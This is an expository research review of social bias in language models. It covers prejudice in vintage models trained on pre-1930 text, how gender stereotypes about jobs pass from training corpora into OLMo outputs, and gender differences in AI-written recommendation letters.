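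The cut-off isn't perfect either. The team filtered out documents with anachronisms, but talkie-1930 can still give some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. When the models came out, the team had not published the training text, so outsiders could not check what else got through. In *Introducing talkie*, a post on his technology blog, Willison (2026) hoped the team would publish it later.

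No published study seems to have measured gender or racial bias in talkie-1930 or its comparison model. Levine and colleagues compared the two models' language skills, numeracy and knowledge. On prejudice, they warn only that talkie-1930 reflects the values of the texts it was trained on and can produce offensive output.

The two models have been tested on one set of questions about the past, *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026). It contains 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. Each question specifies a context, such as an American encyclopedia from 1897. One scoring method checks whether a model gives the authentic answer a higher probability than several wrong or anachronistic ones.

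| Type of question | talkie-1930 | Modern twin |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in missing text | 39.5% | 18.2% |
| Writing that fits a particular author or publication | 24.9% | 13.6% |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 44.0% | 34.1% |

The old text clearly changed the probabilities the model assigns to sentences. But much of the difference may be due to style, since modern models tend to assign low probabilities to authentic answers in old-fashioned prose. A bias test could avoid this problem by using pairs of sentences that are identical except for "he" and "she", or for the name of a racial group.

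### Why the chat version is a poor test

Most people will use talkie-1930 as a chatbot, but the chatbot's answers are a poor guide to the model's pretraining corpus. Post-training began with questions and answers that the team extracted from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Etiquette manuals contain many rules about how ladies should behave, so using them could by itself affect how the chatbot describes women.

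Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged talkie's responses, and the team trained talkie to favour the ones Claude judged better. Talkie's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. In the last stage, the team trained talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that feedback from modern models makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After such feedback, an earlier, smaller version answered in the bulleted lists typical of modern chatbots.

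If the chatbot gives a polite answer about women voting, a reader can't tell whether the politeness comes from the 1930-era text or from Claude. The modern twin also has no chat version to compare the chatbot with.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The researchers tried to keep modern influence out of post-training by limiting the example answers to words from a historical source passage and a short list of function words such as "the". Modern models still helped write the questions and select the best examples, and if that selection favored inoffensive passages, TypewriterLM would seem more tolerant. Even so, its answers should reflect the old text more directly than talkie's do.

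### What the models have written

Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, came closest to measuring talkie-1930's attitudes. They turned 12 moral questions from old opinion polls into unfinished sentences, on subjects including paid work for married women, women in high political office and interracial marriage. They sampled each model's answers repeatedly and generally took the most common one as its position. talkie-1930 and GPT-5.5 had opposite positions on 10 of the 12 questions. On interracial marriage, talkie-1930's position was that such marriages don't work because racial differences prevent harmony.

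The researchers chose morally contested questions, so 10 out of 12 doesn't measure how often the models would disagree in general. GPT-5.5 is a much less suitable comparison than the twin, because it had different post-training and is far more capable. It often declined to take a side until the researchers restricted it to two options. The study describes talkie as instruction-tuned in one place and as having no instruction tuning in another, so it isn't clear how much Claude's feedback affected the answers.

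Yakura and colleagues also compared talkie's positions with the oldest polls available. They matched the majority on five of the eight Gallup questions. The polls date from 1936 or later, and opinion may have changed since 1930, so a mismatch doesn't prove that the model misrepresents opinion in 1930. In free conversation, people noticed that talkie's answers supported equality in the abstract but contradicted it when they asked about particular groups.

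In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026), an independent researcher in Warsaw, looked for prejudice in what a model writes when it isn't asked about any group. He or she trained three small models, the largest with 349 million parameters, on 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and magazines.

Given a period phrase about Jews in Galicia, then a province of Austria-Hungary, two of the models continued it as an antisemitic newspaper column. The smaller of the two repeated a stock accusation against Jewish innkeepers, and the larger imitated a demographic report, with invented population figures that contradicted each other within three lines. Because this kind of prompt tends to elicit hostile text, the results show that the models can produce antisemitic writing but not how often they do.

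To measure that, Kocur gave the largest model 2,577 prompts from documents that mentioned no national, ethnic or religious group. Using a word list, Kocur found that 320 of the continuations, or 12.4%, mentioned one. Kocur read 32 of these in random order and judged 3 of them prejudiced. If the others were similar, about 1.2% of all the continuations would be prejudiced. Because this estimate is based on only three cases, the true figure could plausibly be from about 0.4% to 3%. One person made the judgments, and the word list didn't cover women. Kocur reports no such figure for a modern Polish model, so it is impossible to tell whether 1.2% is unusually high.

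Automated judges would have allowed a larger sample, but they disagreed too much. Kocur had five modern language models score 301 continuations by the same written criterion, and the highest rate of prejudice in any model's scores was 6.3 times the lowest. This is a reason for caution about classifiers such as Celadon, which was trained on a single model's labels.

In *TIMECAPSULE*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) studied associations in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on mostly British text from 1800 to 1875. They chose fifty terms connected with civilization and empire and plotted how the model represented them. "Progress" appeared near "empire", "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary". In BERT, "progress" appeared near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

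The contrast fits what historians know about Victorian ideas of empire, but it is weak evidence about the effect of old text. BERT differs in architecture and training task as well as text, so the text may not explain the whole contrast. The plots also compress hundreds of dimensions into two, which can distort how close two words are. A link between "progress" and "empire" inside a model doesn't show how it would write about people in the colonies.

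On gender, Grigorian and Yaghoobian counted words in the corpus and did not test the model's output. "He", "him" and "his" appear 218 million times and "she" and "her" 43.7 million times, a representation bias of five to one. More than a third of the documents are parliamentary or legal, and Parliament had no women members at the time, so a corpus of Victorian novels would probably be more balanced.

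Luo and colleagues tested their 1913 model on language skills and historical events but not on prejudice. They caution that it reflects only "one possible 1913 worldview" and may produce offensive content, and they plan to add warnings and safeguards to future releases. They point out that later social values could leak into a vintage model and would be hard to detect. Their model had learned about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, because the filter dated some periodicals by the year of their first issue and let modern volumes into the corpus. A vintage model whose answers seem tolerant about race may have learned this from modern text included by mistake.

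### Whose writing survived

A vintage model learns from texts that people published, libraries kept and someone later scanned, and each step leaves some people out. In the 19th century, many people could not read or write, and few of those who could published anything. Grigorian and Yaghoobian note that their corpus under-represents working-class people, colonised people and oral traditions. India appears in it nearly as often as France, but mainly as a place that the British governed, traded with, sent missionaries to or fought over.

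Libraries narrow the selection further. Nearly 98% of the 1913 model's text comes from Harvard's collections, and almost four fifths of the Polish text comes from one library in Kraków. The Polish National Library holds the best press of the period, according to Kocur, but its text was not freely accessible when he collected the corpus. A newspaper that was widely read in 1890 can therefore be missing from a model because of access restrictions.

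These gaps affect prejudice as well as coverage. A corpus may contain hundreds of articles that describe a minority with contempt and hardly any in which its members describe themselves. A model trained on it would be more one-sided than the society was. On other subjects, the model might be less prejudiced than the society, because people said things in conversation that no editor would have printed. Yakura and colleagues stress that the output of such a model isn't a survey of what people thought in 1930.

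Some of the missing perspectives did get into print but are rare in the collections. Underwood and colleagues started their test set with a random selection from Harvard's books, then searched for neglected perspectives and added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books from Bombay, Dublin, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. A developer could give such works more weight in training, as developers have done with Wikipedia by repeating it, but this can't recover perspectives that were never written down or preserved.

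### The case for leaving vintage models unfiltered

Scholars who build vintage models for historical research generally want to keep the prejudice in. Grigorian and Yaghoobian call this "archival honesty". They argue that a Victorian model without racial and imperial assumptions might look harmless but would be useless for studying how those ideas developed. Kocur argues that suppressing the antisemitic output would reduce the model's value to historians. James Zou, one of Garg's co-authors, removed stereotypes from embeddings in earlier work, but he says in Stanford News that researchers can also use those stereotypes to study the past.

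Historians can read the original documents, but a model could also help them estimate how likely a statement was in different settings. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking advice from a conduct book of 1910 and comparing its probability across decades, countries and kinds of writing. This might show that behaviour the manuals condemned was already normal in novels. If a developer had removed sexist passages from the corpus, the probabilities would be wrong for the very subjects being studied. Underwood and colleagues add that no model they tested is accurate enough for this yet.

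Asking a modern chatbot to play a Victorian is easier, but Underwood and colleagues found that recent models exaggerate whatever differs most from modern manners. Women in the models' stories, for example, may be much more pious than women in real 19th-century novels, so a student who relied on such a chatbot would learn a stereotype about the past. In free writing, however, the best modern models still scored 72% on questions about fitting a particular context, against 33% for talkie's chat version. The case for vintage models is therefore stronger for measuring probabilities than for conversation.

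An unfiltered model may also correct people's ideas about the past. Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 people to interact with either talkie-1930 or GPT-5.5. Before the session, both groups thought people a century ago had valued kindness and honesty more than people do now. Afterwards, the talkie group's rating of people a century ago fell from 5.5 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, while the GPT-5.5 group's rating barely changed. The participants knew which kind of model they had. The researchers measured the effect only minutes later, so it may not last.

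The argument that leaving old texts unfiltered is more honest has a weakness, because the historical record is incomplete. Doing so avoids adding a modern distortion, but a model trained on these texts still learns the contempt that colonial officials expressed in print without the replies that nobody published.

Historians and people who clean corpora disagree less than they seem to. Grigorian and Yaghoobian accept filtering for everyday assistants and want unfiltered models only for scholarship and creative work. Kocur advises against any public chatbot without a filter and a clear explanation of what it is. Pleias also left most prejudiced passages in place when it processed its old text. A historian would mainly object to the roughly 1% that it rewrote, since those are the most hostile passages and therefore important evidence. Keeping the originals in a separate research version would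 solve that problem.

### A little old text in a large mixture

Vintage models show that old text on its own can teach a model prejudice. That doesn't mean old text is where a general model's prejudice comes from, since modern web pages contain plenty of their own. As with Wikipedia, the effect of a small amount of old text depends on what else the corpus contains on the subject. If old text makes up a share *w* of the passages about a group, the share of hostile passages in the whole corpus is

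$$p = w\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose that 30% of old passages about a group are hostile and 2% of modern ones are. The figures in this table are invented:

| Group | Old text's share of passages | Hostile passages overall |
|---|---|---|
| One that people write about constantly | 2% | 2.6% |
| A small people known mostly from colonial reports | 60% | 18.8% |

Old text makes almost no difference to what a model learns about groups that modern text discusses often. But if modern text rarely mentions a group, old text determines most of what the model learns about it, even when old text is a tiny part of the corpus. Tests of general models rarely cover such groups, so they could easily miss the effect.

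The prompt matters too, and Kocur's work on spelling suggests how. Polish once allowed both "komisya" and "komisja" for "commission", but only the second type of spelling is standard today. Bielik, a model of modern Polish, used the modern type 96% of the time. Telling it that the text came from a 1905 newspaper made no difference. When it was given four short passages in the old spelling to continue from, the figure fell to 45%.

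Old attitudes might reappear in the same way when someone pastes in a Victorian letter and asks for a reply, even if the model's ordinary answers don't show them. This is only an analogy, since Bielik may have just copied the spelling it was given. Post-training could also teach a chatbot to avoid old prejudices even when it imitates old prose.

A direct test would train several models with different amounts of old text, from none to all of it, and measure bias in each. A small version could be inexpensive, since Kocur's three models cost about $104 to train. The talkie pair already provides the two extremes. If those two models were equally biased, the 2% of old text in the Common Pile's training mix would be unlikely to have a large effect. A big difference between them would matter most for models trained on Common Corpus, where 44% of the tokens come from old books and newspapers.

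## How far job stereotypes can be traced from training text to output

Researchers have traced job stereotypes from training text to output in two generations of open models from Ai2. They treated each body of training text as a whole, so their results show how closely a model's stereotypes match those in its training text, but not how much Wikipedia or old books contributed. Nobody has yet trained a series of models on increasing amounts of old text and measured the bias in each.

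### An ambiguous pronoun

Earlier researchers mostly tested finished chatbots, whose training text they couldn't see. Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, asked four of them who the pronoun referred to in sentences such as "The doctor phoned the nurse because she was late", where the grammar allows either answer.

The test used 15 sentences of this kind, each with one job that people associate with men and one with women. Swapping the jobs and the pronouns gave four versions of each sentence, and every model answered each version three times. The swaps rule out the explanation that a model always chose the subject of the sentence, because it would then pick the doctor in half of the versions and the nurse in the other half, whatever the pronoun.

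The models chose the stereotypically female job 6.8 times as often as the stereotypically male one when the pronoun was "she", and the male job 3.4 times as often as the female one when it was "he". Excluding the 5% of answers that pointed out the ambiguity, the models followed the stereotype about 87% of the time for "she" and 77% for "he".

Kotek and colleagues then added names that showed whom the pronoun referred to, such as Mary for the doctor and John for the nurse. The models matched the pronoun to the right person 97–99% of the time, so the stereotype was a default that clear information could override. The models' explanations for their choices were often false claims about grammar, so a chatbot's own explanation is a poor guide to the source of its bias. The researchers blamed imbalanced training text but could not examine it.

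### Jobs in Dolma and in OLMo 7B

Ai2 released OLMo 7B together with its training corpus, Dolma, which made it possible to compare the model with the text it was trained on. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) retrieved a sample of 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations. They counted words such as "she", "mother", "he" and "uncle" in sentences that named the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Homemaker had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

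The counts are rough. "The nurse took his temperature" adds a male word to the tally for nurses, although "his" refers to the patient. Some words on the list, such as "model" and "conductor", often don't refer to jobs. Errors like these pull the count for every job towards the overall balance of male and female words in the corpus, so Dolma may link women to nursing more strongly than its count shows.

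To sum up the skew in one number, Thaler and colleagues used the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of proportions. If $f_o$ and $m_o$ are the female and male shares of the gendered words for occupation *o*, and there are *N* occupations, the stereotype score is

$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o} \frac{|f_o - 0.5| + |m_o - 0.5|}{2}$$

For homemaker, the shares are 0.848 and 0.152. Each differs from 0.5 by 0.348, so the average difference is also 0.348. With two genders, a job's score is therefore how far women's share is from 0.5, and it can't exceed 0.5. Dolma's average score is 0.25, the same as if every job were split 75:25.

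The researchers then had three versions of OLMo 7B write about the same jobs. One was the base model. Ai2 had fine-tuned the second on example answers and the third, called Instruct, on preferences between answers as well. Of the 23 prompts, 13 were neutral, 5 flattering and 5 unflattering. A neutral prompt asked the model to continue a sentence about a worker's typical day. With four sampling settings and 50 responses for each combination, the models produced just over 3 million texts.

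The score measures how far a job is from an even split between men and women, in either direction. The base model scored 0.35, higher than Dolma's 0.25. The fine-tuned version scored 0.21 and Instruct 0.25. Dolma and Instruct have the same score even though Dolma mentions mostly men and Instruct wrote mostly about women.

A second formula supplies the direction. It subtracts women's share in the training text, $t_o$, from their share in the model's output, $g_o$, and averages the result over the occupations:

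$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{o} (g_o - t_o)$$

For architecture and engineering jobs, for example, Dolma's stereotype score is 0.31 on the male side, which means that about 19% of the gendered words were female. In the base model's texts, women's share was about 12%, so *A* is −7 percentage points. In Instruct's texts it was about 70%, which is 51 points above Dolma's share. The stereotype score fell from 0.31 in Dolma to 0.20 in Instruct, even though women's share had risen far above half.

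| Sector | Base model | Fine-tuned on examples | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and social science | −5 | +32 | +52 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7 | +21 | +51 |
| Cleaning | +3 | +11 | +29 |
| Construction | −7 | +5 | +10 |
| Installation and repair | −14 | −3 | +7 |

The table gives *A*, the change in women's share from Dolma to each model's output, in percentage points. Thaler and colleagues call this amplification, though a negative value shows only that the model wrote about a smaller share of women than its training text did. In personal care, where Dolma leans female, the base model's shift towards men brought it closer to an even split. The base model mostly raised men's share in men's and women's jobs alike, which is a larger representation bias, rather than making men's jobs more male and women's jobs more female.

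Scores for whole sectors can also hide stereotypes. Cleaning scores only 0.02 in Dolma, even though it includes homemakers, who are far from evenly split by gender. The score can be this low only if male-leaning and female-leaning jobs in the sector cancel each other out.

### How strong the link is

The share of women mentioned near a job in Dolma correlated strongly with their share in the base model's output, whichever prompts and sampling settings the researchers used. Differences in prompts and settings explained less than 3% of the variation in how often the models wrote about women. One setting sampled in exact proportion to the model's probabilities, so a low temperature can't explain why women appeared less often in the base model's output than in Dolma.

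However, the counting method might explain part of the reported amplification. In Dolma, the researchers counted every gendered word in a sentence with the job. In the models' output, they kept only texts whose gendered words were all male or all female. Suppose each text mentions two people, each with a 20% chance of being a woman. Then 4% of the texts mention only women and 64% mention only men. Discarding the mixed texts lowers women's share from 20% to 6%, even though the model has added no bias. The effect should be smaller in real stories, where most pronouns refer to one main character, but it works in the same direction as the reported amplification.

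A correlation also doesn't prove that the text caused the output, since both reflect society. The Pythia experiment provides some evidence of causation, because changing pronouns in the training text changed the models' choices. Together, the two studies are good evidence that a base model learns its gender defaults for jobs from its corpus. But Dolma contains web pages, code, scientific papers, Wikipedia and public-domain books, and Thaler and colleagues did not count them separately.

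### Four stages of Olmo 3

Gadhia and colleagues tested a newer model, Olmo 3, using the 7-billion-parameter base model and the versions that Ai2 saved after each of its three stages of post-training. Those stages trained the model on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and then with rewards on tasks that a program can check.

The researchers chose 15 occupations, from carpenter to secretary, and asked each version for short life stories of people who hold them. Half of the people had been to university. In one set of 9,600 stories, the prompt stated the person's gender. In another 9,600, it did not, and a separate language model classified each character as a man or a woman. On the stories with a stated gender, this second model was right 90.5% of the time.

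When the prompt left the gender open, post-training made female characters more common. Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character (the number of women divided by the number of men) were 2.31 times as high after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. For a job that the base model split equally between women and men, the share of women would rise from 50% to 70% after the first stage, 73% after the second and 76% after the third.

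Each later version differs from the base model by a statistically clear margin, but the later versions do not clearly differ from one another. The 95% confidence interval for the second stage runs from 1.65 to 4.65 and includes the estimates for the other two stages. Most of the change had appeared by the end of the first stage.

The job mattered more than the training stage. The odds of a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, while for carpenters they were only 0.006 times as high. To turn these ratios into percentages, assume that the base model made half of its artists women:

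| Occupation | Base model | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | 89% | 96% |
| Doctor | 52% | 78% |
| Artist | 50% | 76% |
| Engineer | 19% | 42% |
| Mechanic | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| Carpenter | 0.6% | 1.8% |

Tripling the odds adds 26 percentage points for artists but just over one for carpenters, so carpenters are still almost all men and secretaries are still almost all women.

As the table shows, the statistical model assumes that each stage multiplies the odds of writing about a woman by the same factor in every job, so it can't show whether post-training weakened a particular stereotype. The researchers' separate comparison of each job with the US workforce is better evidence. All versions wrote about women more often than women's share of the workforce would suggest, except in the most male-dominated jobs, and the gap grew with each stage. In the older OLMo 7B, the factor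 clearly varied by job, with the odds rising roughly fivefold in construction and more than tenfold in science from the base model to Instruct.

Post-training also changed how varied the stories were. When the prompt stated the gender, the base model's stories about women were slightly more varied than its stories about men. After the last stage of post-training, the stories about women were less varied, by about half a standard deviation. This shift appeared only when the prompt mentioned gender, so a test that never mentions it would miss the shift.

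### Why the fine-tuning examples do not account for the shift

Gadhia and colleagues checked the 2.1 million examples from the first stage of Olmo 3's post-training and found 7.7% more female words, such as "she" and "aunt", than male ones. Female words therefore made up 52% of all gendered words. That surplus is far too small to explain why the odds of a female character more than doubled, if the model simply copied the proportions in its fine-tuning examples. And when the examples mentioned a job, the worker was usually a man.

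The examples for the older model leaned further towards men. Thaler and colleagues found that 61% of the gendered job associations were male, yet training on these examples greatly increased the share of women in the output. They suggest the examples helped because they were more balanced than Dolma. That could explain a shift towards an even split, but not why the fine-tuned version wrote mostly about women in some sectors.

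The check on Olmo 3 counted jobs only in users' messages, but fine-tuning mainly teaches a model to write the answers. If users mostly wrote about male engineers but the answers often invented female ones, the count would have missed this. Counting only the invented people in the answers would be a better test.

Preference training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, so the difference between the two answers matters more than how many men appear in both. In the preference data for OLMo 7B Instruct, the average gender imbalance towards men was 20.4% in the rejected answers and 12.8% in the preferred ones. Training on these pairs could therefore lead a model to write about more women, even though men outnumber women in both sets of answers. Thaler and colleagues offer this as a likely explanation, but neither they nor Gadhia and colleagues tested it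 by retraining a model on altered preferences. Gadhia and colleagues also examined only the first-stage data, so the sources of any later changes in Olmo 3 remain unknown.

### Two base models that lean in opposite directions

The two models already differed before any post-training. Women made up a smaller share of the people the older model, OLMo 7B, wrote about than they did in Dolma or the US workforce. The newer model, Olmo 3, gave women a larger share than the workforce did in nearly all of the 84 occupations from which Gadhia and colleagues chose their 15, so the choice of those 15 can't explain the difference.

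The prompts might explain the difference in results. Thaler and colleagues gave the base model the start of a sentence about a worker, with no mention of gender. Gadhia and colleagues asked for a personal story and told the model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. Text that mentions gender may be more likely to go on to describe a woman, because writers often treat men as the default and don't mention their gender.

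*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (Belem, Seshadri and colleagues, 2024) shows how much wording can matter. It tested 28 models on pairs of sentences that were identical except for the pronoun, using only words with no strong link to either "he" or "she" in the Pile, a large public training corpus. A model counted as even-handed on a pair if neither version was more than 1.65 times as probable as the other.

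The models treated the two genders evenly in only 9–41% of the pairs. AIhub's *Are models biased on text without gender-related language?* (2024) reports that most of them preferred "he" in "We appreciate that he's here" but "she" in a sentence about someone who plans adventurous vacations.

One of the models tested, the base model OLMo 7B, appeared biased towards women or towards men depending on the type of sentence. On short everyday sentences, the share of pairs in which it favoured "she" was 48 percentage points higher than the share in which it favoured "he". On two sets of sentences about jobs, "he" led by 72 and 67 points, even after the researchers removed sentences with strongly gendered words.

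Belem and colleagues conclude that the bias may not be a simple effect of the training text. Their evidence is weaker than it seems, because their measure of a neutral word corrects for how common each pronoun is. If "he" is three times as common as "she" in a corpus, a word counts as neutral when it appears near "he" three times as often as near "she". A model that had learned these proportions exactly would still assign a higher probability to "he" in a sentence made of such words. The shortage of women in the text could therefore explain a higher probability for "he", but not the higher probability that OLMo 7B assigns to "she" in everyday sentences. GPT-3.5 wrote those sentences, and their style may have contained cues that a count of single words can't detect.

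Context also affects models' internal representations. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, measured how feminine or masculine first names were in the representations of four models, including a version of OLMo 7B. A name's representation became more feminine when the text called the person a nurse, and more masculine when it called the person a comedian. These measurements were only a limited guide to the models' predictions about people's jobs.

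The training text is another possible reason for the difference between the two base models. Olmo 3 was trained on a newer mixture, and its midtraining data included instructions with responses and text written by other language models. If those models already tended to produce female characters, Olmo 3 could have acquired the same tendency before its own post-training began. In that case, a base model from 2025 no longer reflects only what people wrote. Nobody has tested this. A simple first step would be to give both base models both sets of prompts and count the characters in the same way. If the difference disappeared, the prompts or the counting would be responsible, and otherwise the cause would have to be in the models' training.

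### More women in the same order

Commercial chatbots also tend to write female characters. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* covers ten models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, each of which wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. At least 80% of the main characters were women in 35 of the occupations, and men in only 5. The models also wrote mostly female characters for some jobs that people rate as neutral or slightly male, such as lawyer.

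The study then ranked the jobs from most male to most female for each model. It compared each model's ranking with one from US labour statistics and one from a 2003 survey in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. All ten models' rankings were closer to the survey than to the labour statistics. For Google's Gemma 2 27B, the rank correlation was 0.72 with the survey and 0.62 with the labour statistics. Roughly speaking, the model put 86% of job pairs in the same order as the survey and 81% in the same order as the labour statistics.

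That difference is modest, and the comparison puts the labour statistics at a disadvantage. For example, the survey rated writers and authors separately, while the statistics combine them, which makes it harder for the statistics to match the models' ranking exactly. But Kotek and colleagues also found that chatbots' choices matched people's perceptions better than employment figures. Models plausibly learn from text how people imagine a job, and not just who does it. A count like the one for Dolma could test this by checking whether the corpus matches the survey or the labour statistics more closely.

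A chatbot can also write about many women and still describe them in stereotyped ways. For *More of the Same* (2025), Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 write profiles of people in 63 occupations, using prompts that didn't mention gender. Women generally made up a larger share of the profiles than of the US workforce, and the difference was greater in the two newer models. In many jobs that women dominate, over 90% of the profiles were about women. A developer aiming for equal numbers would have to lower that share.

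The researchers next compared the wording of profiles about women and men in the same occupation. Words related to empathy, yoga, passion, diversity and inspiration were more typical of the women's profiles, and words about sport were more typical of the men's. The researchers also explicitly asked the models for profiles of women and of men. These resembled the profiles of the same gender that the models had written when no gender was specified, and the resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o mini than in the older GPT-3.5. The models therefore did not assign gender at random to otherwise similar doctors.

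Mickel and colleagues suspect that the companies deliberately increased the number of women, but note that OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained GPT-4o mini. Olmo 3's post-training also led to many more female characters, although the gendered words in its fine-tuning examples were almost evenly balanced. A large excess of female characters in a chatbot's stories therefore doesn't show that its developer intended it.

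### What would isolate Wikipedia and old books

Neither study of Ai2's models isolates the effect of Wikipedia or of public-domain text. The easiest next step would be to repeat the Dolma count separately for each source. If old books linked engineers to men much more strongly than web pages did, the books would at least be a plausible cause of that stereotype in the models' output.

Testing whether job stereotypes in Wikipedia cause those in a model's output requires new training runs, but researchers would learn little by removing Wikipedia from a modern mixture like Olmo 3's, where it makes up 0.04% of the text. Suppose that women's share of the gendered words near a job is 40 percentage points lower in Wikipedia than in the rest of the text, and that both mention the job at the same rate. Removing Wikipedia would then raise women's share in the training text by only 0.016 points, and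 chance differences between two training runs would probably hide an effect that small. Wikipedia and its sister sites make up 8.6% of the Common Pile's training mix, so under the same assumptions removing them would raise women's share by 3.4 points, which a large test could detect.

A useful experiment would therefore train a series of small models on the same number of tokens, with Wikipedia supplying, say, none, 5%, 10% and 20% of them and web text the rest. If the share of male engineers in the output rose steadily with the share of Wikipedia, Wikipedia would have caused the increase. A second series could use old books in place of Wikipedia.

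Balancing the biographies in some of the 10% models would show whether the effect comes from the biographies or from something else about encyclopedic writing. The researchers would test every base model with both kinds of prompt, then repeat the tests after giving all the models identical post-training. Differences that disappeared after post-training would matter to people who build on base models, but hardly to chatbot users.

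## Recommendation letters written by language models

A story about a nurse or an engineer can show which gender a model assumes. In a recommendation letter, the user supplies the gender through the candidate's name and pronouns. Letters therefore test only for stereotyping bias, where a model describes a woman differently from a man with the same record.

A letter's wording can affect a career. Employers may use letters in the first round of selection, before any interviews, according to *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* Letter writers also have a reason to use a chatbot. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025) asked medical faculty to rate letters for residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. The faculty, who didn't know that AI had written some of the letters,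 gave those an average rating of 4.14 and the traditional ones 3.29.

### Letters that people wrote

Researchers mostly compare agentic language, which describes someone as leading, achieving and taking the initiative, with communal language, which describes someone as warm and helpful. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023) cites several studies in which agentic descriptions made a candidate seem more hirable. It also cites Dutt and colleagues (2016), who found that women were half as likely as men to receive an "excellent" letter.

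*What's in a Name?* (Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues, 2024) summarises reviews of recommendation letters for medical posts. Letters about men had more words like "accomplished", while those about women had more like "compassionate". Other studies it cites found more faint praise in letters about women, such as "She can do the job" instead of "She is the best for the job".

Not every study finds such differences. *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (Mao, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of letters for orthopaedic surgery residencies that found no significant bias against women. A review of AI in medical training, *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education*, describes one study that found no difference by gender or race, and another in which Black applicants' letters were the most positive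 and Hispanic applicants' letters the least positive.

Alexander, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Gender Cues in Academic Recommendation Letters*, examined 8,992 letters to an American anaesthesiology programme. They changed every "he" to "she", every "father" to "mother" and so on, then trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to predict each applicant's gender from the remaining wording. It was right 63% of the time, but 69% of the letters were for men, so always predicting "man" would have been more accurate. Still, DistilBERT labelled 40% of the women's letters as women's, compared with 26% of the men's, which suggests that the wording contained some information about gender, but not much.

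Words that suggested the applicant was a woman included "delightful" and "children", while "humble", "military" and "combat" suggested a man. "Combat" probably reflects military service, which more men have done, rather than the letter writer's attitude. Researchers can't fully separate these explanations using real letters because the applicants have different histories. With a language model, they can change only the applicant's gender.

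### Kelly and Joseph

Wan and colleagues had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and Alpaca, a small model from Stanford, write recommendation letters. They first gave ChatGPT only a short description, such as "Kelly, a 20-year-old female student" or "Joseph, a 20-year-old male student." They combined five ages with 12 occupations, which gave 60 letters for each name.

The researchers compared the letters with an odds ratio. Suppose that a word *w* appears $m_w$ times among the *M* adjectives in men's letters and $f_w$ times among the *F* adjectives in women's letters. Then

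$$\text{OR}(w) = \frac{m_w/(M-m_w)}{f_w/(F-f_w)}$$

An odds ratio above 1 means that the word is more typical of men's letters. Suppose the men's and women's letters each contain 10,000 adjectives, and "warm" appears 20 times in the men's and 50 times in the women's. The odds ratio is (20/9,980) / (50/9,950), or about 0.40, so the odds of "warm" are about 2.5 times as high in the women's letters. If "warm" appeared only twice in the men's letters and five times in the women's, the ratio would be nearly the same, but chance could easily explain the difference.

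Because there were so few letters, Wan and colleagues calculated ratios for whole lists of words instead of single words. The ratio was 1.18 for agentic words, 1.07 for words about leadership and 0.91 for communal words. The differences are modest, and because there was only one name per gender, some of them may come from the names rather than from gender.

### Letters based on Wikipedia biographies

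In their main experiment, Wan and colleagues supplied a biography with each request, as a real user might. For each biography, they took two random paragraphs from the career and personal-life sections of a person's Wikipedia article and made a man's version and a woman's version, with new names and matching pronouns. ChatGPT wrote letters for 3,014 pairs, and Alpaca produced 4,228 usable letters from the same material.

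The Wikipedia text was in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test what a model learns from Wikipedia in training. Both candidates in a pair had the same biography, so Wikipedia's choice of facts about women and men can't explain a difference between their letters. However, the swaps were imperfect. One of Alpaca's letters praises a man called Christoph Walters for playing Shug, a female character in the film *The Color Purple*. Clues like this would probably make the two letters in a pair more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the differences.

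The ten adjectives most typical of ChatGPT's letters for women included "warm", "emotional" and "stunning". The men's list included "respectful" and "reputable", but also "generous", "charming" and "kind", which hardly fit the stereotype. "Weekly" was on the women's list, and "orange" was on Alpaca's list for men. These odd entries suggest that some words ranked high because they were rare.

The evidence on style is stronger. Wan and colleagues trained a classifier to label sentences as agentic or communal, then divided the difference between the men's and women's averages by its standard error. A result of about 2 is usually enough for statistical significance. Both models wrote more agentic sentences for men, with results of 10.5 for ChatGPT and 8.4 for Alpaca. ChatGPT's letters were also more positive about men, and Alpaca's letters about men were more formal.

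A high score shows that a difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but with thousands of letters, even a small difference can produce a high score. In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (2024), two of the researchers, Wan and Chang, later measured letters from the biography experiment with a more accurate classifier. They report that 57.5% of the sentences about men were agentic, compared with 55.2% of those about women, a difference of about half a sentence in a 20-sentence letter.

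### Bias in invented details

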